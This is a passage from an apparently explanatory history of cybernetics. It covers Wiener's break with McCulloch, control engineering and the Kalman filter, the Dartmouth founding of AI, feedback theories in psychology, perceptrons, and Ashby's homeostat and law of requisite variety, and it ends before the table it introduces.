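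The break ended the planned work on feedback in living nervous systems. Brown says that McCulloch's group was devastated and stopped developing Wiener's ideas, and he endorses the biographers' judgement that this was the "death knell" of cybernetics as a unified field. Wiener himself continued to work in biology, although Dyson wrongly says that the break ended his venture into it. He did most of his work on brain waves after he left Mexico in 1952, with colleagues from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital. They used an autocorrelator, a machine that applied the statistics of his prediction theory to scalp recordings and brought out regular rhythms invisible in the raw traces. He also worked with Paul Hahn on leukaemia, which they saw as a disease in which the body still regulates its white blood cells but at the wrong level.

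### Money or leadership?

Wiener's refusal of military money did not leave related research short of sponsors. Most American science jobs came to depend directly or indirectly on military agencies, as Dissent's *Arms and the Man* complained, and cybernetic research shared in this money. The Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois relied heavily on military contracts. A lecture on MIT's history, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, quotes Wiesner recalling that Wiener's cybernetics had fired everybody up, and that they had followed its ideas about information from communications and computing into the human sciences. After losing Wiener, McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin kept their funding, remained in the same laboratory and published a celebrated study of the frog's eye in 1959.

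The timing also counts against the idea that a lack of money weakened the movement. In the four years after the *Atlantic* letter, Wiener's book became a best-seller, the Macy group began publishing its proceedings, and McCulloch's group assembled at MIT. The serious damage to joint work came after 1951. Von Neumann accepted government money and built a computer with it, but he too drifted away from the Macy meetings, and his grants did not produce a discipline of cybernetics.

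The case for a loss of leadership is stronger, but Wiener was already overcommitted before his break with McCulloch. He had missed the Macy meeting of March 1951, months earlier, because he was lecturing in Paris. His fame had committed him to more groups than he could serve, and he wrote that the movement had grown beyond his control. He also disliked administration and might never have founded a department even if he had kept all his friends. Dyson offers a third explanation, that Wiener wrote about continuous signals just as digital machines were taking over, while Shannon's theory was digital, clear and easy to apply. If he is right, engineers would have turned to Shannon even if Wiener and McCulloch had stayed on good terms.

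Money and leadership were also partly connected. By staying out of military computing, Wiener kept away from the projects that were hiring and training young engineers, and so lost influence over them without anyone losing a grant. Triclot makes the related claim that the politics of the refusal partly explain the later split between cybernetics and artificial intelligence, but he gives no case of a researcher who changed course because of those politics.

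Letters or grant applications in the archives showing that Wiener, Rosenblueth or McCulloch abandoned a project because only the military would pay for it would support the view that a lack of money weakened the movement. The electronics laboratory's budgets from 1947 to 1955 would provide a further test. If spending on feedback and the nervous system held steady while joint projects between Wiener's and McCulloch's circles disappeared after 1951, the loss of a leader would be the better explanation. If those projects were already dwindling before the quarrel, neither the refusal of money nor Margaret Wiener's dinner-table accusation could explain much of the decline.

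## Why did control engineers take the mathematics and leave the rest?

Control engineers took Wiener's statistical treatment of noisy signals because it was the one thing they lacked. They had worked out feedback for themselves before the war, mostly for telephone amplifiers and electric power. Wiener's question about the nature of purpose gave them nothing to calculate, because a customer or designer had normally chosen the goal before the engineer started work.

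### Feedback before Wiener

Mindell follows four American groups that developed feedback devices between the wars, each with its own idea of stability. For the Sperry Gyroscope Company, stability meant an aircraft that flew level or a ship that held its course. For Bell Laboratories it meant a telephone amplifier that did not oscillate, and for electrical engineers at MIT it meant a power network that kept running after a lightning strike. The fourth group, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance and its contractors, built machines for aiming naval guns and kept them secret.

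Much of the theory that later engineers learned came from Bell Laboratories. Harold Black's amplifier could break into oscillation, and in 1932 his colleague Harry Nyquist published a way to predict when it would. An engineer cuts the loop open, sends in a steady oscillation, and compares what comes back with what went in. Every lag in the loop makes the oscillation smaller and later. At some frequency it may come back half a cycle late, so that the correction adds to the error instead of reducing it. If it is also as large as when it went in, the closed loop will keep the oscillation going without outside input.

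This explains why the heated room with three equal lags could not have a gain above 8. At one frequency, each lag delays the oscillation by a sixth of a cycle and halves its size. After three lags it is half a cycle late and one-eighth as large, so a gain of 8 restores it to full size. This simple rule fails for some loops, so Nyquist's full test plots the response at all frequencies as one curve and counts how often the curve winds around a critical point. The test is effectively a black-box method, because it uses the loop's response to oscillations rather than a description of its parts.

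Hendrik Bode turned the test into a design method by measuring how far a loop was from instability. At a gain of 4, the three-lag room has a gain margin of 2, since doubling the gain would make it oscillate. Its phase margin, the extra delay it could tolerate, is about 27 degrees of a 360-degree cycle. Harold Hazen published a theory of servomechanisms at MIT in 1934. He classified the devices and shifted attention from where a machine settles to how it behaves before it settles, which is important when a gun has to track a moving target.

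### How much did Wiener add?

In his memoirs Wiener claimed credit for "transferring the whole theory of the servomechanism bodily to communication engineering". The claim is hard to accept because Nyquist and Bode were communication engineers and already had a theory of feedback. Mindell notes that Wiener rarely cited work on feedback done between Maxwell's article and the end of the war, and that he worked on only two of the NDRC's eighty control projects. The number of projects proves little by itself, because one project can matter more than all the others.

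The better evidence is that engineers elsewhere had similar ideas about people. Sperry came to regard the operators of its equipment as "human servomechanisms". George Philbrick, of the NDRC's fire-control group, wrote in 1945 that people are always tracking something, and that the error in alignment serves as "datum for its own annihilation". Philbrick may have known "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), but Hazen made his proposal about gunners two years before that paper.

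Secrecy probably inflated Wiener's share of the credit. The NDRC's records stayed classified until the 1970s, after participants had written their memoirs and historians had settled on a version of events. Wiener had given up secret work and could address the public, while many of the other engineers could not. In a review of *Between Human and Machine*, the book that grew out of Mindell's thesis, Haigh (2003) compares cybernetics in the 1950s to chaos theory in the 1980s, both new ways of looking at the world promoted by breathless best-sellers.

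Still, Mindell's history leaves Wiener with two contributions. Engineers had compared operators to servos to build better equipment, whereas Wiener proposed a general theory that included animals. He also brought statistics into control with a theory of prediction and filtering, which Kolmogorov had partly anticipated. This theory solved a problem engineers had at the time.

### What the textbooks kept

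Control engineers had to track aircraft by radar, and a radar echo flickers. A servo quick enough to follow a turning aircraft will also follow the flicker, while a slower one smooths out the flicker but falls behind the aircraft. Wiener's mean-square error combined both faults in a single number.

Engineers had their own textbooks before *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, so a student could learn servo theory without it. MacColl's came out in 1945, and *Theory of Servomechanisms*, by Hubert James, Nathaniel Nichols and Ralph Phillips, in 1947. The second came from MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory and drew its examples from radar tracking. In its introduction, Ivan Getting, who had run the laboratory's fire-control work, cites Wiener as one of nine predecessors.

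Wiener's account of filtering was too difficult for most engineers, and in 1950 Bode and Shannon published a simpler one. They treated a random signal as the output of a circuit fed with unrelated shocks. The engineer works back from the signal to the past shocks, carries their effects forward, and ignores the future shocks, which nobody can predict. In the earlier example of an aircraft's sideways deviation, each value is 0.9 times the last plus a shock of variance 0.19. A forecast two seconds ahead leaves out two shocks. The later one adds 0.19 to the error variance, and the earlier one, multiplied by 0.9, adds 0.9² × 0.19 ≈ 0.15. The total, 0.34, matches the result from the normal equations.

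In *Engineering Cybernetics*, Tsien (1954) openly limited himself to the parts of cybernetics with direct engineering applications. Hsue-shen Tsien (Qian Xuesen in the modern spelling) was a rocket scientist at Caltech who left for China in 1955 and became the leading figure in its missile programme. He described Wiener's subject as the organisation of "mechanical and electrical components for stability and purposeful actions", which leaves out the animals that Wiener's subtitle includes.

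Tsien wanted control to be a science and not just a craft. He thought it deserved a general theory like fluid mechanics, which is useful to aeronautical engineers, hydraulic engineers and meteorologists although it is not about designing any particular thing. According to a January 1955 Caltech notice, he had developed his book, *Engineering Cybernetics*, for a course on stability and control. It contains a great deal of analysis and does not discuss gadgets, as Tsien promised in the preface.

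Tsien borrowed more widely than the servo textbooks had. The bookseller Purple Culture's chapter list for *Engineering Cybernetics* includes Wiener and Kolmogorov's filtering theory but also ultrastability, Ashby's idea of a machine that changes its own settings until it becomes stable. Another chapter is about making reliable systems from unreliable parts, a subject on which von Neumann had lectured at Caltech in 1952. So Tsien did not object to speculative ideas if he could design something with them.

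Gao (2014), in an article for the sixtieth anniversary of Tsien's *Engineering Cybernetics*, identifies a different strength in the book. Control theorists had assumed they knew the properties of the system they wanted to control, but Tsien pointed out that these can change unpredictably. Gao thinks the science Tsien had in mind is "still in the making".

### Kalman's filter

From 1957 the engineers also had an international organisation, the International Federation of Automatic Control. Thirty participants at a conference in Heidelberg had signed a resolution in September 1956 to create it (Breivik and Sand, *Jens Glad Balchen*, 2009). Its founders modelled it on the United Nations, with one member organisation per country, and left the word "cybernetics" out of its name.

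The federation held its first congress in Moscow in 1960. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born engineer working in Baltimore, told the delegates in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* that engineers' understanding of the fundamentals was still superficial. He thought the only basic advance so far was Shannon's theory of information. That same year, Kalman published a new approach to Wiener's prediction problem.

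Wiener's formula requires stable statistics and, in its full form, an infinitely long record of the past. Kalman started instead from the state of a system, the smallest set of numbers that, together with later inputs, determines its future. For a body moving along a line under known forces, position and velocity are enough. A computer then has to store only the current estimate of the state and the variance of its error. When a measurement arrives, it updates both and can discard the measurement.

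The simplest case is a quantity that drifts at random, such as the zero point of an instrument. Suppose it changes at each step by an unpredictable amount with variance 1, and that each measurement of it has an error with variance 1. This is a random walk. Its variance keeps growing, so it is not stationary. If *P* is the error variance of the latest estimate, then by the time of the next measurement the drift has raised it to

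*M* = *P* + 1.

The filter moves the old estimate toward the measurement by a fraction *K*, called the gain:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (measurement − old estimate), where *K* = *M*/(*M* + 1).

The 1 in the denominator is the variance of the measurement error, so the gain is high when the old estimate is doubtful and the measurement is good. The error variance after the update is (1 − *K*)*M*, which in this case equals *K*. Starting with no information except a first reading of 10:

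| Step | Measurement | *M* | Gain *K* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0.667 | 11.33 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.667 | 0.625 | 11.13 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.625 | 0.619 | 13.52 |

When *M* stops changing, so does the gain, and *M* = *M*/(*M* + 1) + 1, which simplifies to *M*² − *M* − 1 = 0. The positive solution is *M* ≈ 1.618, which gives a steady gain of about 0.618. The typical error of the estimate is 0.79, compared with 1 for a raw measurement. If a reading is missing, the computer adds another 1 to the variance and gives the next reading a weight of 0.72.

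Kalman's method and Wiener's give the same answer for a stationary signal with a long record. But Kalman's also works from the first measurement, handles signals whose statistics change, and suits a small computer. Engineers adopted it quickly, most famously for navigation in the Apollo programme.

The filter has a weakness that Tsien would have recognised. The calculation of *M* and *K* never uses the measurements, so it can't reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose the drift has a variance of 4 but the engineer has entered 1. At the steady gain of 0.618, the true error variance is 1.13, which is worse than using the raw measurements, but the filter still calculates it as 0.618. An engineer can catch this by checking whether the measurements differ from the predictions by more than the model implies.

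### The goal as an input

In another paper of 1960, Kalman treated control in much the same way. The designer writes down a cost, and the mathematics finds the controller that makes the total cost smallest. Let *x* be the error at each step and *u* the correction, which takes full effect by the next step. The designer charges *x*² + ρ*u*² per step, where ρ is the price of effort. The best policy is always to correct a fixed fraction of the error:

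| Price of effort, ρ | Fraction of the error to correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 |

At a weight of 1, the problem leads to the same quadratic equation as the filter. The theory gives the best fraction for any weight, but it gives no reason to prefer a weight of 1 to a weight of 20, or to want the error at zero, so someone has to supply both the weight and the goal.

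Control engineers accepted goals set by others, which often let them prove that a design was the best way to pursue a given goal. They gave up the 1943 paper's question of what makes one outcome a goal and another a side effect, but this hardly affected their work. A torpedo designer already knew that the navy wanted to hit ships, and the examples philosophers argued over, such as Taylor's boulder and Jonas's hungry animal, would not have changed any of the torpedo's settings.

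Taking only the mathematics did have a hidden drawback, because the mathematics influenced which goals engineers chose. Kalman minimized squared quantities for convenience, as Wiener had with squared errors, but the Camp Davis tests had shown that a smaller squared error need not mean more hits. An engineer who minimizes a squared quantity because the problem is easy to solve has chosen a goal, perhaps without noticing.

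### Where the name survived

A Norwegian university department kept the name "cybernetics", although its founder came to the subject through a textbook on servomechanisms. Jens Glad Balchen was a student in Trondheim in 1949 when he found Gordon Brown and Donald Campbell's *Principles of Servomechanisms* (1948), which he said changed his life. He spent a year at Yale, set up a control laboratory in Trondheim in 1954, and was among the thirty who signed the Heidelberg resolution. Wiener spent four days with his group in March 1964, shortly before he collapsed and died in Stockholm.

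The department took the name Engineering Cybernetics in 1972. According to Breivik and Sand, the change reflected its growing work in biology, oceanography and medicine. Balchen's definition of cybernetics covered ships, chemical reactors, organs, shoals of fish and groups of people, which brought back the animals that Tsien had left out. But he treated them all as dynamic systems to model and control. Breivik and Sand call servo engineering, automatic control, cybernetics and systems engineering more or less synonymous.

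The group's best-known success shows that taking the mathematics and leaving the rest could work well. An offshore drilling or diving vessel often has to stay in one place without an anchor. Balchen and his colleagues wrote that a system for this should keep the vessel within specified limits with as little fuel and wear as possible. They used a Kalman filter to separate the rapid rocking caused by waves, which cancels out, from the slow drift, which the propellers have to correct. Their system also measured the wind and corrected for it before it moved the ship. The first prototype went to sea in 1977, when the American company Honeywell dominated the market. By 1980 the Norwegian firm Albatross was supplying every new installation.

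Balchen had more difficulty with fish than with ships. In 1975 he began a project to model the ecosystem of the Barents Sea, including currents, plankton and migrating fish, to guide harvesting. Marine researchers were unused to his approach, and he told many of them that their methods were silly. His opponents got the project stopped in 1983. Breivik and Sand say that the same researchers later adopted linked models of the kind he had proposed. They are admirers writing in the journal Balchen founded, but their account suggests that the obstacle was partly a question of who had authority over the sea, which had never been in doubt when a shipowner set the specification.

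The department is still large. As of 2026, *Strategy 2035* from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) lists engineering cybernetics among the subjects of the technology faculty's seven departments. The Research Council of Norway's *Evaluation of Mathematics, ICT and Technology 2023-2024* (2024) counted 26 full and associate professors and 96 doctoral students in the department in October 2022, and found that it educates more than 80 per cent of the country's master's graduates in the field. One of the department's three research groups works on cybernetics in the life sciences.

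NTNU's Department of Engineering Cybernetics is essentially a control engineering department. Johansen and Hovd (2009), in *The Department of Engineering Cybernetics at NTNU*, write that it aims to stay among the best-recognised European universities in control engineering. The Research Council of Norway rated its research excellent but worried about heavy workloads, thin administrative support and dependence on outside grants. The council's evaluators also thought the department might be too big to coordinate easily, but expected the success of the "engineering cybernetics" brand to make reorganising it difficult.

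## Why did artificial intelligence and cognitive science break away?

Artificial intelligence and cognitive science broke away because their founders wanted to explain reasoning and language, and computer programs that manipulated symbols were more useful for this than feedback loops. The break was also partly personal, because John McCarthy, the mathematician who named artificial intelligence, wanted to avoid Wiener.

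### The Dartmouth summer

In 1955 McCarthy was an assistant professor at Dartmouth College. He and Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a book on the theory of machines. Shannon wanted a modest title, and they settled on *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" with his next project, so he called it artificial intelligence.

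In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), a collection of essays by philosophers and sociologists, John McCarthy gave another reason for inventing the term "artificial intelligence". He wrote that he had done so partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided". He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him. McCarthy wrote this more than thirty years later, but the documents from 1955 are consistent with it. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The seven topics they listed included language, abstraction and self-improvement, but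 not feedback.

The break was incomplete, however. Another of the proposal's seven topics was networks of artificial neurons, on which it cited Pitts and McCulloch, and Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in such a network. The four men asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500, which Robert Morison described as "a modest gamble". Morison, who handled the request for the foundation, had also helped to approve Wiener's exchange with Rosenblueth.

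The Dartmouth meeting ran from about 18 June to 17 August 1956. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs it from participants' notes. Between three and eight people came on a typical day, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. In 1950 Ray Solomonoff had told a girlfriend that cybernetics was his chief interest. Ashby, McCulloch and Bigelow attended for a time, but Wiener is not on the paper's list of attendees.

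On 23 July Ashby described his homeostat, a machine that rewired itself whenever it became unstable, trying new connections until it settled. The notes record two weaknesses. The machine had no memory of earlier solutions, so after it learned to handle a second situation, relearning the first took as long as before. The time it needed also grew exponentially with the number of units. If each rewiring has an even chance of suiting any one unit and must suit them all at once, four units need 16 attempts on average and twenty need about a million. McCarthy thought speeding up this kind of search was the only real problem. Ashby agreed, but according to Ray Solomonoff's notes he had fewer ideas about how to do it.

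McCarthy's group also differed in its choice of tool. Ashby had built a special machine to embody his theory, whereas McCarthy and his friends came to think that intelligence was a matter of programming existing computers. McCarthy says that Dartmouth was the first place where anyone publicly emphasised this idea, although Alan Turing had put it in print in 1950. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had already written a program, the Logic Theorist, that searched for proofs in symbolic logic.

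The meeting's participants did no real joint work, and McCarthy thought the direct scientific results were meagre. In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, Mitchell concludes that the meeting was mainly useful for distinguishing AI from several related efforts and defining what the field would work on.

### A problem for two jugs

The founders of AI accepted the cybernetic account of purpose. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, says that AI researchers thought the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had settled the question of whether a machine could have a purpose. Philosophers were still arguing about it, but AI researchers, like control engineers, could take the goal as given, and they wanted to know how a machine finds a way to reach it. Newell points out that animals clearly have purposes but limited intelligence.

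Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), explained where he thought error correction fell short. Engineers had studied many "adaptive" servomechanisms that work by hill-climbing. Such a device changes each of its settings slightly, notes which changes improve its performance, moves in that direction and repeats. Minsky admired the method because the work of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. But the device can stop on a small peak when there is a higher one nearby. Worse, he thought, in difficult problems a small change usually makes no difference, so the device wanders aimlessly.

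An old puzzle illustrates the first of these troubles. Someone has a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap, and wants exactly four litres in the large jug. The jugs have no markings, so the only useful moves are to fill a jug, empty it, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The error is the difference between four litres and the amount in the large jug. A feedback rule makes whichever move reduces the error most, and stops when no move reduces it.

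The rule first fills the large jug, which cuts the error from 4 to 1. Then it is stuck, because no available move reduces the error further. Emptying the large jug raises the error to 4, pouring from it into the small jug raises it to 2, and filling the small jug leaves it at 1.

A search program does not need the error to fall. It lists every state it can reach in one move, then every new state it can reach in two, and so on. The puzzle has only 16 possible states, and the program finds the goal among those six moves from the start:

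| Move | Large jug | Small jug | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fill the large jug | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Pour large into small | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Empty the small jug | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pour large into small | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Fill the large jug | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Pour large into small until it is full | 4 | 3 | 0 |

After the fourth move, the error is as large as it was at the beginning. With a marked jug, a tap and a drain, an ordinary feedback controller would settle at four litres without any planning. Feedback would work even with these jugs if the error were the number of moves left, which falls steadily from 6 to 0. But nobody can tell that number from looking at the jugs without having solved the puzzle.

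Search had its own problem, because there were often too many possibilities to check. Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search of draughts (checkers) at about 10⁴⁰ and in chess at 10¹²⁰. So AI programmers relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but do not guarantee a solution. They also tried what Minsky called planning, which meant replacing a large search with a smaller one. If a problem takes 20 moves with ten choices at each, it has 10²⁰ possible paths. A program that can identify three landmarks, five moves apart, has only four searches of 100,000 paths each. Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, used feedback again. It compared its present state with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and it too could get stuck on a small peak.

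The two groups still drifted apart. Newell recalls that until the early 1960s everyone with a mechanical theory of the mind went to the same conferences. They then sorted themselves by several preferences at once. Those who thought in continuous quantities tended to study the brain, recognition and learning, and ended up in electrical engineering departments. Those who thought in programs studied problem-solving, took inspiration from psychology, and ended up in computer science. Newell admits to being a partisan in this history, but he thinks AI and pattern recognition should by almost any account have been one field.

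The AI group also found its own sponsors. In 1958 McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, who had once worked with Wiener on speech for the deaf, that they wanted to start an AI laboratory at MIT, and he welcomed the idea. A few years later the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider began funding AI through a new office of the Defense Department's research agency. McCarthy believed the field would have grown much more slowly if its researchers had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and electrical engineers.

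### Hammering a nail

Psychologists borrowed more directly from cybernetics. In the 1950s most American experimental psychologists were behaviourists, who studied how stimuli produce responses and avoided talk of the mind. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) argued that something has to organise experience between the stimulus and the response. They replaced the reflex with a feedback loop called the test-operate-test-exit (TOTE) unit.

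Hammering a nail is the standard example. Suppose the head stands 30 millimetres above the board and each blow drives it in by up to 12. The carpenter tests whether the head is flush, sees that it isn't, and strikes. He tests again and sees it at 18 millimetres, then at 6, and strikes each time. On the fourth test the head is flush, so he exits. Each strike contains a smaller unit, in which he lifts the hammer if it is down and brings it down if it is up.

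This is negative feedback, but it differs from that of a servomechanism, which makes larger corrections for larger errors. A TOTE test only has to return yes or no, and the answer decides which instruction comes next. Programmers would have recognised the structure as one loop nested inside another. The unit therefore led psychologists from feedback toward programs. It also needs a representation of what a fully driven nail looks like. The psychologist Lois Bloom, who dates present-day cognitive psychology to this book, quotes its central problem as "how actions are controlled by an organism's internal representation of its universe".

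William Powers, a physicist and engineer at a veterans' hospital in Chicago, took feedback in a different direction. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) took about six years of work. His main claim was that behaviour controls perception. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a sympathetic account of his theory, illustrates this with a car's cruise control, which varies the fuel to hold the speed it senses at 65 miles an hour. An observer who knows the setting can predict how long a journey will take, but not how much fuel it will use, because that depends on hills and wind.

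A driver chooses the speed that cruise control maintains, but nobody can set a person's goals in the same way. Powers proposed that the nervous system is a hierarchy of control systems in which each level's output sets the goal of the level below. His theory eventually had eleven levels. A fever shows how a goal can change. When the body's target temperature rises from 37 to 39 degrees, a patient at 38 shivers and asks for blankets although he is already hot. When the target drops back to 37, he sweats at 38.

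Powers also tested what a person is controlling by disturbing the suspected variable and seeing whether the person resisted. A man walking for exercise will refuse a lift, but a man walking only to get a newspaper may accept one. For simple tasks, a researcher can make such tests exact. *Models and their worlds*, in which Powers and a colleague compared theories of tracking, tests the model against one person's behaviour instead of an average over many people. The theory is much less precise about higher levels of control. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* says that a mother who flies to her sick son is controlling her perception of herself as a good mother. That may be true, but no one can measure this perception, so a psychologist could give the same explanation if she stayed at home.

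### Sentences

TOTE and Powers's hierarchy explained little about language, which became the main test for theories of the mind. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) recalls that he first tried to apply Shannon's information theory to psychology. Shannon had modelled English as a Markov process, in which the last few letters or words determine the probabilities of the next. Miller came to accept the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that no such process could produce the sentences of a natural language.

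The trouble appears in a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing". A process that predicts each word from only the previous two would have just "the cabinet" to work from, and is likely to continue with "is". Using the previous five words would fix this sentence, but a speaker can always put more words between "keys" and the verb. Chomsky's rules treat "the keys to the cabinet" as a unit headed by a plural noun, so its length makes no difference. Correction after each mistake does not by itself explain what a speaker learns. To explain that, a psychologist needs to describe the rules in the speaker's head.

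Miller dates the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at MIT. Newell and Simon presented the Logic Theorist, Chomsky spoke about grammar, and Miller discussed the limits of short-term memory. Rochester reported on a computer simulation of learning by groups of nerve cells, so the symposium still included work on neural networks. Miller left convinced that psychology, linguistics and computer simulation were parts of a larger whole.

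*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* partly blames the neglect of cybernetics on the digital computer, which suited symbols better than continuous quantities. This can be only part of the explanation, since digital computers easily simulate feedback loops. Programs had the more specific advantage of letting psychologists write a theory of how someone proves a theorem, run it, and compare its steps with what the person did. Newell says that psychologists had no tradition of such theories, and that AI researchers discovered them and brought them to psychology.

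By 1978 cybernetics had become a small part of cognitive science. That year Miller and a committee diagrammed the field for the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which was about to fund it. Their diagram linked six disciplines through eleven existing areas of joint research. One of these areas was cybernetics, defined as the use of computer science to model the brain.

### The perceptron

The best-known learning machine of the period was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It combined the threshold neuron of McCulloch and Pitts with correction by feedback. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong answer, it adjusts the weights to make that answer less likely next time.

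In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines have strict limits. The simplest example is a unit that should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold θ. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ must be at least zero. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight must be greater than θ. But then their sum is also greater than θ and the unit fires when both inputs are on, so no training can produce weights that work in all four cases.

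A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can solve the problem, but it was hard to train because an error at the output does not show which hidden units caused it.

People often credit the book with ending the first period of research on neural networks, but it can't have caused the separation from AI, which Newell regards as complete by 1965. In 1971 the organisers of the main AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition, but Newell says this only confirmed what had already happened. AI researchers had mostly lost interest in the subject by then, because recognising letters seemed trivial to them compared with proving theorems.

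### The return of learning from error

That judgement has not lasted. Today's leading AI systems, including those that prove theorems, are neural networks that learn by reducing error or increasing reward. A language model starts with random weights and predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. After each batch of predictions, a computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers.

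In the simplest case, adjusting a network's weight follows the same mathematics as the delayed controller whose corrections could settle or grow out of control. Suppose a single weight is a distance *d* from its best value and the error is *d*²/2, so the slope of the error is *d*. If each step moves the weight back by *K* times the slope, the distance changes from step to step exactly as the controller's error did, and too large a *K* makes the weight swing further away each time. Engineers who train large networks face the same danger when they choose a step size.

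Minsky objected that hill-climbing fails on hard problems because they offer no gentle slope. Networks largely avoid this because training adjusts the network's tendencies instead of the solution itself. For example, training can raise a network's probability of emptying the small jug from 10 to 11 per cent, even though the move itself can't be made gradually. With enough examples, a network can learn to make moves that lead to the goal even when they increase the visible error. Minsky also saw that hill-climbing copes well with more settings, and this advantage became decisive once networks had billions of weights.

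Mira and Delgado (2006), in *A Cybernetic View of Artificial Intelligence*, blamed AI's modest results in its first fifty years partly on its neglect of the cybernetic pioneers. The success of neural networks since then partly supports them. Cyberneticians had been right to take learning and networks seriously when most AI researchers did not, and at least one line of descent from cybernetics to neural networks is direct. Bernard Widrow, an engineer who apparently visited the Dartmouth meeting, published a learning rule with Marcian Hoff in 1960. Their rule adjusts the weights after every example, moving them toward the solution of Wiener's normal equations without requiring the autocovariances to be measured first.

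But most of the methods came from elsewhere. Astronomers and surveyors were minimising squared errors in the early nineteenth century, and in 1951 statisticians worked out how to approach a solution in small steps from noisy data. Backpropagation, which calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to an error, applies the chain rule of calculus. Control engineers used a version of it around 1960, a Finnish student of numerical analysis published the general form in 1970, and psychologists and computer scientists made it popular in 1986. Learning from reward draws on experiments with animals and on the mathematics of planning decisions over time. It also has roots in early AI. Arthur Samuel of IBM was teaching a computer to improve at draughts, and his program was one of only two with results to report at Dartmouth.

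Wiener's theory also does not describe what a trained network does when someone uses it. Error correction happens mainly during training. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, and the network may solve a problem by writing out steps in words or symbols, trying one approach and then going back to try another, much as Newell and Simon would have expected. McCarthy was wrong to think that learning by continuous correction was a dead end, but he was right that the way to build intelligent machines was to program digital computers, and engineers run nearly all of today's networks that way.

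## How much can a regulator control?

A regulator is the part of a system that acts to keep outcomes within a desired set despite disturbances. It needs enough different responses to do this, and enough information to choose the right one. In 1956 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) calculated the minimum variety of responses a regulator needs, a result known as the law of requisite variety. He measured variety by the number of distinguishable states, often using the logarithm of that number. Control theorists later worked out how much information a regulator needs.

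### A machine that rewired itself

Ashby trained in medicine and spent most of his career in English mental hospitals before joining the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois in 1961. He thought of the brain mainly as an organ for adapting to new situations, and in 1948 he built the homeostat to show how a machine could also adapt.

The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from its central position, the stronger the current its unit sent to the other three, and these currents moved their magnets. Depending on the strength and direction of these connections, the magnets either returned to the centre after a push or swung further and further away.

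If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved a rotary switch to the next of its 25 positions, which changed the unit's incoming connections. Ashby had taken the settings from a published table of random numbers. The switch kept moving to the next position until the magnet stayed within bounds. Together, the four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

Ashby called this ultrastability. An ultrastable system corrects small errors by ordinary feedback, but changes the feedback itself when some essential quantity leaves its safe range. In one test, Ashby reversed a connection by hand in a single running unit. The magnet swung out of its safe range, and the switch went through three settings that failed before reaching one that worked. In another test, he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had thought of doing only after building the machine. The homeostat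 reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but became unstable when he removed it.

An ordinary autopilot wired to the ailerons backwards will make every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. Ashby argued that an ultrastable autopilot could safely be wired at random, because it would keep changing its connections until it corrected rolls. But the aircraft would have to survive the failed attempts. In a 2022 interview for The Santiago Boys, the historian Andy Pickering emphasises that the homeostat, Ashby's ultrastable machine, contained no representation of the world. It could reject a bad setting but could not predict which setting would be good.

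This is why large homeostats are slow, a weakness raised at Dartmouth. If each unit has an even chance of settling on each attempt and makes one attempt a second, 59 units that must all settle at once would need longer than the age of the universe. If each unit could keep a good setting while the others went on searching, they would take about seven seconds on average. That works only if changes in one unit do not upset the units that have already settled. Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system must consist of parts independent of one another much of the time.

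### Nine disturbances, three responses

A regulator that lacks a suitable response cannot find one by searching. Ashby's law sets the minimum number of different responses a regulator needs. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* says the law is perhaps the most famous principle of cybernetics, and that some would call it the only successful one.

Suppose a dial has nine positions, numbered 0 to 8 in a circle. It starts at 0, and a disturbance turns it forward by 0 to 8 places. The regulator sees how far the dial has turned and can turn it back by 0, 1 or 2 places. The table gives the final position, with the regulator's choice in bold.

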